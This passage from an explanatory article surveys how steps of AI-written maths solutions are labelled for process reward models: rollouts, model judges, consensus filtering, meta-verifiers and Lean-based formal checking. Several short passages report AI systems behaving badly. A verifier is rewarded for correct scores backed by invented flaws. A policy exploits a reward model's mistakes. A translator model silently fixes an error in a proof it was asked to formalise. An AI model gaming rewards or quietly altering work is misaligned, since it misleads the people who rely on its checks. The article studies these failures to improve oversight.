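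They also had each model attempt each problem from scratch 16 times, and called the share of attempts that succeeded its self-confidence on that problem. Underestimates occurred mostly on problems with low self-confidence. For the stronger Qwen model, overestimates were concentrated on problems with high self-confidence, which fits the idea that a capable model repairs the mistakes it is given. Labels were more accurate overall on high-confidence problems, and when they misplaced an error there, they usually put it only slightly too late.

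Their method, SCAN, uses these patterns in three ways. It drops wrong-answer solutions to problems on which the model's self-confidence is low. It allows for errors found slightly too late, by giving soft labels to the two steps before the first zero and hard labels to the earlier ones. If no rollout succeeds after step 6, for instance, steps 4 and 5 get soft labels and steps 1 to 3 are labelled correct. Finally, it divides each soft label by the model's self-confidence, with a maximum of 1:

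corrected label = min(soft label / self-confidence, 1)

Suppose a strong model solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time from a certain step, while a weak model's rates are 50% and 25%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a corrected label of 0.5 for both models. This separates the effect of the step from the difficulty of the problem, at least roughly, so Ding and colleagues can mix labels from different models.

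Testing a ten-step solution would take another 80 rollouts, so when a solution to a high-confidence problem reaches the right answer, they assume every step is correct instead of testing it. With this shortcut, they produced 197,000 training examples in about 375 hours of GPU time.

When Ding and colleagues tested their cleaning method on ProcessBench, the share of noisy examples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of the improvement probably comes from leaving out problems the model finds hard, so the remaining labels cover easier material.

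The PRM trained on the full dataset had a first-error F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 of a similar model trained on PRM800K. Ding and colleagues measure the improvement from 19.9, the score of the untrained base model when asked to find errors. Comparing results with and without SCAN's cleaning better isolates the effect of cleaning. In an experiment that also used labels from a larger language model, cleaning raised the F1 from 52.5 to 60.8.

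The average also doesn't show that the SCAN model raises many false alarms. On Omni-MATH, it found the exact error in 37.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 29.8% for the model trained on PRM800K. But it recognised only 53.1% of flawless solutions as correct, compared with 86.3% for the other model. This might be acceptable for rejecting bad solutions, but probably not for rewarding good ones.

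Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find errors in solutions with right answers. This may be tolerable for the problems a model usually solves on MATH, the source of their training problems, but it would be a much greater weakness on olympiad problems. In a small check of 60 ProcessBench examples, their PRM was right about 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors.

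### Positive steps that rarely succeed

Hard labels treat a step with one successful rollout out of 16 the same as a step with 16. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that steps with very few successes often behave like mislabelled ones. They studied a dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with images, in which each of the 3.2 million steps had 16 rollouts. Only 3.6% of the steps had a negative hard label.

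They trained PRMs on three selections, each containing a quarter of the solutions. The first was random. The second took the solutions with the lowest average success rates, which raised the share of negative steps to 12.6% but also included many positive steps with low success rates. The third favoured solutions with both positive and negative steps. It had nearly as many negative steps (11.0%) and a higher average success rate, 0.72 compared with 0.60. The PRM trained on this mixed selection performed best, followed by the one trained on the low-success selection and then the one trained on the random selection.

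Training on more negative steps helped, especially when the positive labels were reliable. Li and colleagues used this finding to design a score that favours solutions with mixed labels and high success rates among their positive steps. A PRM trained on the top-scoring 10% of the data performed as well as one trained on all of it.

To explain why noisy labels waste training data, they use a simplified model in which each label has the same probability η of being flipped. If q is the ideal model's probability that a step is correct, the average squared size of a training update is proportional to:

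(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

Without noise, updates are largest for steps the ideal model is unsure about, where q is near 0.5 and there is most to learn. With η = 0.25, the first term disappears and the update size no longer depends on q. Real Monte Carlo errors are not spread evenly like this, so the formula explains the general effect but does not predict how large it is.

The experiment is indirect evidence that rarely successful steps are wrong, because Li and colleagues inferred this from how well the PRMs trained. The number of successful rollouts alone cannot show whether a step is correct. The probability that exactly one of 16 rollouts succeeds is 37% for the wrong step, which has a 5% chance of success per rollout, and 33% for the correct step, which has a 10% chance. Leaving out rarely successful steps makes the positive labels cleaner, but it also removes some correct steps in hard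 problems.

### Labelling the change in success

A label can also record how much a step changes the policy's chance of success. *PRInTS* (2025) does this for agents that answer questions by searching for information over many steps. It calls the change the step's information gain:

information gain = success rate after the step − success rate before it

The researchers estimate both rates from rollouts and train a PRM to predict the difference. They also train it to prefer whichever of two candidate steps has the larger gain.

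This adjusts for the problem's difficulty by subtraction, whereas SCAN uses division. Restating the problem about t modulo 23 would have a gain of about 0, even though GPT-4 rarely solves that problem. A wrong step that lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 would have a gain of −0.3, although its hard label would almost certainly be positive. But a valid step can also have a negative gain. Rewriting t(t + 2) as t(t − 21) would have one if it made GPT-4 more likely to go wrong.

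The difference is also noisier than either rate alone. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, and success rates near 0.5, the standard error of the gain is about 0.25, so a real improvement of 0.1 would usually be too small to detect. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 200 rollouts at each point.

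## Can a language model label the steps?

A language model can also read a solution and mark which steps are wrong. It does not need a known final answer, so it can label proofs as well as problems with short answers. It judges whether each step is correct, whereas rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. But it can get the mathematics wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the model whose work it checks.

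### What the judge sees and returns

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. The prompt contains the problem and the solution to be checked, divided into numbered paragraphs, but no reference solution. The judge analyses each paragraph in turn and rechecks the calculations. At the first error it stops, explains the mistake, suggests a correction and concludes that the solution is incorrect. Steps after the first error get no label, as in PRM800K and ProcessBench.

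A judge can compare each step with a reference solution. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych have a model find the parts of the question, the reference and the rest of the solution that are relevant to a step, then explain whether the step is correct. A step may correspond to several reference steps or to none, so the judge can accept a different but valid method. On MATH problems, labeling this way used an average of 4,591 tokens per solution, compared with 10,569 for rollouts.

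Rizvi and colleagues compared labels from a judge and from rollouts with human labels on 56 MATH and 30 GSM8K examples, using Llama-3 8B for both methods. The judge and the rollouts were almost equally accurate, at 76.2% and 76.4% on MATH and 87.5% and 87.3% on GSM8K. However, the judge more often accepted wrong steps, while the rollouts more often rejected correct ones.

Judges also differ in how much they write. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one verifier to give only a verdict on the final answer, another to give a verdict on each step, and a third to write a rationale before each verdict. A rationale takes more tokens to generate, but a person or another model can check it.

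A judge that samples its words with some randomness can give different verdicts on the same solution, so users often run it several times. They can average the verdicts, take the majority, or reject the solution if any run reports an error. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, and the runs are independent. With eight runs, a majority detects the flaw only 6% of the time, but at least one run detects it 94% of the time. Rejecting a solution when any run reports an error also produces more false alarms: if each run wrongly rejects a correct solution 2% of the time, at least one of the eight will reject it 15% of the time.

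### Comparing human, judge and rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues trained similar 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from people, the judge and rollouts. The human labels came from PRM800K. The judge and rollout labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, which Qwen models had written. The table gives each PRM's first-error F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
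|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

The comparison between the judge and the rollouts is cleaner, because only the labels differ. The PRM trained on rollout labels did better on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems, where a policy often fails to reach the right answer even from a correct step. On Omni-MATH, it passed only 54.4% of the flawless solutions and found the exact error in 12.1% of the flawed ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 95.4% of the flawless solutions but found the exact error in only 22.3% of the flawed ones.

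The ten-point lead of the human labels is harder to interpret because people labelled different solutions. OpenAI's models wrote these solutions for MATH problems, and OpenAI selected many of them because they were wrong but convincing. Changing the dataset can shift the score by more than ten points even when the type of label stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of PRM on Math-Shepherd's 440,000 samples, which also have rollout labels, the average F1 was only 28.9, 11 points lower than with their own rollout dataset. The two datasets differ in size and in the models that produced them, so the 11 points do not measure the effect of the solutions alone.

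The result also depends on the judge. When asked to find first errors in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. Labels from the stronger model might have reversed the order of the first two rows, so this January 2025 comparison is weak evidence of how human labels would compare with those from a 2026 judge. Some accuracy was also lost in training, since the PRM trained on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's labels scored about 15 points below that model. The PRM was much smaller and gave its scores without writing an analysis.

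The order was different when the PRMs chose among eight finished solutions. Rollout labels led with 65.9%, followed by judge labels with 65.3% and human labels with 64.9%, all slightly below majority voting.

### Keeping solutions on which judge and rollouts agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, an approach they call consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step, or if neither found one. Suppose the judge rejects step 3, but one rollout from step 3 repairs the mistake and none succeeds from step 4. The rollouts then place the first error at step 4, so the filter drops the solution even though both methods detected an error.

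About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on them clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

The filter requires the judge and the rollouts to agree on a label, so the rollouts only decided which 40% of the judge's labels to keep. Zhang and colleagues compared the filtered set with the full sets. To measure how much this selection helped, they would also need to train a PRM on a random 40% of the judge's labels. If that PRM did as well as the one trained on the filtered set, the full dataset was larger than necessary.

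Filtering also changed how hard and soft labels compared. On 3 million unfiltered solutions, PRMs trained on the two kinds performed about equally well. After the filter had halved the dataset, hard labels did substantially better, both at finding errors and at choosing solutions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label below 1 on a sound step adds noise, and estimating that label from only eight rollouts adds more. The result is also to be expected because, after filtering, the hard labels match the judge's verdicts, while the soft labels still record the policy's success rate. The experiment therefore partly repeats the comparison between a judge's labels and rollout labels.

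They also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before calling a step correct, but performance fell steadily as the threshold rose. This need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that steps whose rollouts rarely succeed often behave like mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues favoured data with fewer such steps, whereas a higher threshold labels them all incorrect, including the correct steps in hard problems.

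Whether filtering removes mistakes or ambiguous cases depends partly on how often the judge and the rollouts err together. Rizvi and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation for steps they could match with a single piece of evidence. Their judge caught 70% of the wrong steps and passed 84% of the correct ones, while the rollouts caught 85% and passed 67%. If the errors are independent and half the steps are wrong, the two methods agree on about 63% of steps. If only those steps were kept, about 8% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 23% to 24% for either method alone.

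But the discarded solutions are not a random sample. They include cases where a competent judge is right and the rollouts are wrong, because the policy recovered from a wrong step or failed after a correct one. An expert may find these cases clear, and a verifier needs to learn from both kinds.

The Qwen team's released models show that a PRM can still perform well despite this loss. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained with hard labels and consensus filtering, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger judge that helped label its data scored 61.2. It also located the error in 53.9% of the flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. A PRM can outperform a model that labelled its data if the filter removes many of that model's mistakes, although this PRM also started from a model specialised in mathematics.

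ProcessBench cannot show what filtering loses on ambiguous steps, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that experts could not agree on. A direct test would be to have experts label a sample of the solutions the filter removed. If the experts agreed with one another and usually with the judge's labels, the filter would be discarding good labels, but if they disagreed with one another, it would be removing ambiguous solutions.

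### Verifiers that reason before they judge

The PRMs in these comparisons output a score immediately. Generative PRMs first write a critique, in which they can recalculate a sum, try a counterexample or revise a verdict. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues studied such verifiers in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025).

They began by prompting open reasoning models to act as judges, without further training. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift F1 by three to four points. Many responses contained no usable verdict. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

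Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of these problems with a small amount of training. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000, with about 8,000 step labels in total, whose verdict on every step matched the human labels. Models fine-tuned on these critiques, called ThinkPRM, still write a critique before giving a score.

The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat a PRM that the researchers trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels, by up to 8 F1 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. On a sample of 200 Omni-MATH solutions, the lead rose to 15 points when ThinkPRM had to recheck its own verification. Since both verifiers started from the same model, the gain probably comes from letting the model use its existing ability to reason. The figure of 8,000 labels somewhat understates the human work because it leaves out the labels the researchers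 used to reject other critiques.

Those human labels were important. When Khalifa and colleagues instead kept critiques whose final verdict matched the correctness of the answer, they obtained 128,000 critiques rather than 65,000, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse. Rizvi and colleagues object that the method needs step labels to select its training data, when step labels are what is hard to get. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using rollout labels where no human labels exist, but errors in those labels would affect which critiques are selected.

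*GenPRM* (2025) reasons about the solution and also runs code to check it, which adds information from outside the model. In the cosine problem, a short program would expose the false identity by showing that cos 208° and cos (−28°) have opposite signs. GenPRM outperformed earlier PRMs on ProcessBench and improved further with more computation per solution. Code helps less when a solution omits a case or uses a theorem without justifying it, unless someone can turn the gap into a calculation.

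Writing a critique also introduces new errors. Khalifa and colleagues found that once ThinkPRM rejected a step, it became more likely to reject the steps after it. If the first rejection is mistaken, several more can follow. The model's scores also tended to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them poor measures of its uncertainty.

A model can match the human verdicts and still give unsound critiques, for example by rejecting an incorrect step for a bad reason. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their training critiques may be spurious.

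### Checking the critic: DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek address this weakness in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their verifier lists the flaws in a whole proof and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. The verifier does not label every step, but a precise description of a flaw shows where the argument fails.

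To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. They then used reinforcement learning with the following reward for the score:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This rewards a verifier for giving the right score, regardless of its explanation. If an expert gave a proof 0 because it omitted a case, a verifier could give it 0 because of a supposed error in a correct calculation and still receive the full reward.

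Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check critiques. Given the problem, the proof and the critique, it judges whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. Experts graded critiques in the same way to provide its training data. A critique gets 1 if all its objections hold, its score fits the flaws and it contains no errors of expression. It gets 0 if all its objections are unfounded, and 0.5 in all other cases. The researchers multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score now earned nothing if all the alleged flaws were invented.

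The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it. Expert grades for a fresh set of critiques would be stronger evidence that the critiques improved.

The meta-verifier has another limit, which its instructions state openly. If a critique reports no flaws, the meta-verifier must accept it as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. It can catch a false accusation but not an oversight. DeepSeek relies on repeated verification to catch oversights, and uses this to label new proofs automatically:

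1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw several times, and a majority of these checks must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

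The procedure works because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. Suppose each critique has a 10% chance of finding a real flaw. The chance that at least one critique finds it is 57% with eight independent critiques and 99.9% with 64. The meta-verifier then filters out the false alarms. But if the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw at all, no number of critiques will find it, and the proof gets a perfect score.

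Automatic labels replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no agreement rate, so these labels are hard to compare with those of the human judges in the Open Proof Corpus.

The strongest support comes from the proofs the system wrote. DeepSeek used the verifier to train a proof generator, which then wrote and revised many attempts at each problem. Each proof was checked 64 times, and human experts graded the best attempts. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its attempts. This is good evidence that the verifier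 can guide a search for proofs, but it covers only a few competitions and does not show how often the verifier rejects sound proofs.

A successor from July 2026 partly addresses the problem of critiques that fail to mention a flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a verifier with a meta-verifier that compares each critique with experts' assessment of the proof, so a critique can lose reward for missing a flaw the experts found. The final system runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs do. On proofs held out from training, it scored 82.1 on Rough F1, substantially above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. This approach requires expert assessments during training, which DeepSeek's last two rounds had avoided.

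### Shared blind spots

Repeated checks help most when their errors are independent. A judge built from the same model as the policy may accept the policy's mistakes for the same reasons the policy made them. This is a particular concern for DeepSeek, which started each new proof generator from the current verifier and used a single model to write and check proofs in its final tests. The Qwen team also used models from one family to write the solutions, continue them and judge them.

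Evidence suggests that language models make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

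Such correlations can cancel much of the benefit of a panel of judges. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 2.7% of errors get past all three. But if every judge misses the same 20% of errors, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest, each still misses 30% overall, while about 20% get past all three, and adding more judges would barely lower that figure.

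However, these studies measure answers to questions, and checking a written step is a different task. A model might fail to solve a problem and still notice that someone has divided by zero. When DeepSeek's generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So even if a model is overconfident about its own work, a closely related model may not be. DeepSeek later trained the generator to assess itself more honestly by rewarding accurate self-criticism as well as good proofs.

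The Qwen results also count against the strongest form of the objection. The judge and the rollouts behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's labels came from Qwen models, yet it did better on ProcessBench, which uses human labels, than a PRM trained on human labels. Shared blind spots evidently did not prevent it from learning to find many errors that people recognise. But it still failed to locate the mistake in 46% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and the average does not show whether Qwen models tend to make those mistakes.

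A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from another company, although the correlation among accurate models limits the benefit. Reference solutions, executed code and known final answers provide information that does not depend on the judge. To measure the remaining risk, researchers could collect solutions with expert-confirmed errors from several models and have each model judge all of them. If a judge misses more errors in solutions from its own family than in equally difficult solutions from other families, the difference would estimate how much independence the developer loses by using that judge.

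## Can a formal proof checker settle whether a step is correct?

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has exactly one meaning. A Lean user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every inference follows one of a fixed set of rules. Everyone who runs the kernel on the same file gets the same result. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or on whether a reader would find it convincing.

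Once Lean accepts a proof of a formal statement, experts have almost no reason to dispute it. They only need to check that the proof adds no extra axioms and does not use "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a claim without proof. However, language models usually write solutions in ordinary language, so a person or another model has to translate each step before Lean can check it.

### From a written step to a label

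Suppose a solver simplifies (x² − 4)/(x − 2) to x + 2. Labelling this step takes three stages:

1. A language model translates the step into a formal statement, with its premises and its claim.
2. A prover, which is a program or model that writes formal proofs, looks for a proof of the statement or of its negation.
3. The label depends on which proof, if any, Lean accepts.

The obvious translation is that (x² − 4)/(x − 2) = x + 2 for every real number x. This is false. When x = 2, the left side is 0/0, which Lean defines as 0, and the right side is 4. The statement needs the premise that x is not 2, which the solver never wrote down:

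`theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x ≠ 2) : (x^2 - 4) / (x - 2) = x + 2`

The proof is now short. The numerator factors into (x − 2)(x + 2), and x − 2 cancels because it is not zero.

The translator must also specify what kind of number x is. If it declares x a natural number, Lean replaces negative differences with 0. Setting x = 1 then gives 0 on the left and 3 on the right, so the statement is false in Lean even with the extra premise. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that written proofs rarely restate such constraints, because readers infer them from context.

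Whether the translator should add x ≠ 2 depends on the problem. If the problem says that x is greater than 2, the premise already follows. If it asks for all solutions to an equation, the solver may have overlooked a case, and adding the premise would hide the mistake.

There are four possible results:

| Result | What it shows about the formal statement | Label for the written step |
|---|---|---|
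| Proved | The claim follows from the premises | Correct, if the translation is faithful |
| Refuted | The claim can be false when the premises are true | Incorrect, if the translation is faithful |
| Not proved or refuted in time | Nothing | None |
| Not translatable | There is no statement to check | None |

A formal proof shows that the step follows, but not that the solver justified it. Lean would accept the unexplained "therefore t = 17" from the modular arithmetic problem, because a prover can supply the missing working.

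### How many steps can a checker label?

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 wrote for MATH problems. GPT-4o translated each step into Lean or classified it as needing no checking, for example because it only repeated something already stated. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then made up to 16 attempts to prove each Lean statement.

The translator produced 30,809 statements that Lean could read, or about 71% of the steps. The prover proved 25,017 of them, or 57% of all steps. Coverage also depends on the subject. Only 873 of the statements were about geometry, which Liu and colleagues say can be hard to express in Lean. The prover proved 72% of these, compared with 82% of those in number theory.

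Safe does not try to disprove statements, so its "proof failed" result covers false steps, bad translations and true statements that were too hard for the prover. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of an error. Of the steps Safe proved, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove. These figures are not error rates, because a sound step can appear in a solution with a wrong final answer, but the gap would be much wider if a failed proof reliably indicated a mistake.

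Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *StepProof*, give clearer evidence that a missing proof does not imply an error. They used a small model, Llama 3 8B, to translate GSM8K's reference solutions to grade-school maths problems, which are correct, into Isabelle one sentence at a time. After one attempt, 79.6% of the solutions had no verified step. After ten attempts, 50.5% still had none, and only 27.9% were fully verified. A labeller who counted unproved steps as wrong would have marked 72% of these correct solutions as flawed, even after ten attempts.

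Hu and colleagues also made simple manual changes to solutions to 100 number theory problems so that each step suited the checker better. The share of solutions that was fully verified rose from 6% to 12%. The changes did not make the mathematics any easier, so at least some of the original failures came from the wording.

These systems used small or early models, and provers have improved since. On the Lean project's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, the leading prover had solved 264 problems by early September 2026, while the leader in the table from 1 June had solved 45. The organisers may have added problems since June, so the two numbers do not measure the rate of progress. Still, results from a 2024 prover limited to 16 attempts give little evidence of what a current prover would leave unproved.

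Even incomplete results can help choose among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to score a solution from its sequence of results, then combined this with a PRM's score. The table shows how often each method chose a correct solution from five candidates on MATH500.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 50.5% | 78.9% | 39.3% |
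| Lean results only | 55.1% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 58.1% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| That PRM combined with an ORM | 59.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| Safe (Lean results combined with a PRM) | 60.0% | 80.4% | 52.4% |

The Lean results alone did worse than the PRM, but combining the two did best. For Llama 3.1, adding an ORM to the PRM instead produced most of the same gain without formal checking. Safe's remaining lead was 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. For DeepSeekMath, its lead was 2.3 points. Safe also needed about four to eight times as many model queries as a PRM, which Liu and colleagues consider an obstacle to using it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

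### Is the translation faithful?

The main objection to formal checking is that a written step must first be translated into a formal statement, and someone still has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. A proof checker such as Lean cannot check this.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solver concludes that it originally cost $36. The Lean statement includes the premise that the sale price is 0.4 times the original, and the prover shows that the answer follows. But the translator worked out the 0.4, so Lean did not check that a 60% discount leaves 40% of the price. If the translator had written 0.6, Lean would have refuted a correct step.

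To measure such errors, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare each Lean statement with the step it came from. It rated 80.9% as good matches, 0.4% as fair and 18.6% as poor. They cite figures of 72% and 93.5% for two other collections of translated mathematics. If each step has an 81% chance of being translated faithfully, and errors are independent, a nine-step solution has only about a 15% chance of having every step translated faithfully. The 81% is uncertain because it comes from a language model, which has the same weaknesses as the judges in the previous section. Liu and colleagues say only that it agrees with what they saw when they checked examples by hand.

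A translator that aims for a proof Lean will accept can also repair the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, and asked it to write their argument in Lean. Their proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation.

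A developer who labelled every step of the original proof as correct because the Lean version passed would be wrongly judging the steps by the overall result, as outcome supervision does. Translating each step separately would avoid this. The false factorisation, stated on its own, fails at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1 and the factored form is −1. But this works only if the translator keeps the error, and training a model to produce provable statements rewards it for correcting the error.

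Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the problem is unsolvable in general. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, in which an algorithm must decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this. The result rules out a translator that is correct on every possible text, but it does not show how often a good translator will err on ordinary algebra. The measured rates are more useful for that.

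People can review the formal statements instead. The organisers of the Lean leaderboard do this with new problems, while a program checks the submitted solutions. This makes sense for a whole theorem, because reviewers only have to check one statement and the definitions it uses, and can skip the proof however long it is. For step labels, they would have to check a separate statement for every step, and many of those statements would take more expertise to read than the steps. Formal checking therefore saves much more human work on final results than on step labels.

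### Training on problems that are already formal

Developers can avoid translation errors by starting with formal problems. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this approach, called FoVer. In FoVer, language models write solutions in a formal language, a program labels each step, and a PRM learns from the labels. Developers hope the PRM will then also recognise errors in solutions written in ordinary language.

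In their example, the premises are that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. A solver writes two steps:

1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

For each step, a solver program called Z3 looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. It finds none for step 1, so step 1 is correct. For step 2, it can make A and B true and C false, so step 2 is incorrect. C does follow from the original premises, but the step cites the wrong premise. The labels are certain because the written solution makes clear which premises each step uses.

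Kamoi and colleagues used Z3 to label steps in logic problems and Isabelle to label steps in word problems stated formally. They collected 40,000 steps, half correct and half incorrect, and used them to train process reward models (PRMs) based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench's ordinary-language solutions, using AUROC, the probability that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one. Average AUROC rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

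The gains in choosing solutions were smaller. With seven candidates per problem, average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama as the base model and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. Most of the Llama gain came from one benchmark, and accuracy on MATH fell slightly. On three reasoning tasks unlike the training problems, such as working out when someone was free, accuracy with the Llama-based PRM rose from 74.0% to 80.0%. Two PRMs trained on rollout labels for mathematics scored lower, at 74.0% and 77.2%. The Qwen-based PRM gained only one percentage point.

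What models learn from formal labels evidently carries over to reasoning in ordinary language. However, the ProcessBench comparison is with the same models before training, so it does not show that formal labels are better than an equal number of human ones. *VeriBound* (2026) notes that no theory explained why this transfer should work, and proposes mathematical bounds on the error that a PRM trained on formal labels makes on new tasks.

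A formal checker's verdict on a step can depend on how the step is translated. In one problem, the solver has to find an integer x, correctly derives x < 245/45 (5.444…), and then shortens this to x < 5.44. The trained PRM scored this step 0.68, while the untrained model scored it 1.00. Kamoi and colleagues call the lower score overly strict because the rounding does no harm. A formal checker would accept the step if the translation includes the premise that x is an integer. If x can be any real number, the checker would reject it, because 5.442 satisfies the first inequality but not the second.

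A PRM trained this way can also make mistakes, even though the labels it learned from are certain. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM predicts whether a step is correct instead of checking it, so a policy can still learn to exploit its mistakes. The paper proposes rewarding a model with direct programmatic checks, which works where each step is a call to a function with a precise specification.

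### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed results on hundreds of open problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unformalised results could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes ten earlier results that OpenAI published in August, all with formal proofs.

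OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI's own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the one that led to the withdrawals.

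By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Lean reliably catches a sign error if the error survives translation into Lean. But a model asked to formalise a manuscript could correct the sign without reporting it, as GPT-6 Astra corrected the factorisation. Lean would then accept the proof even though the manuscript still contained the error.

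Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. OpenAI released the paper in September with a Lean formalisation of its results. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version is weaker because it uses m + 5, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The paper's versions may well be true, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but Lean has not checked them.

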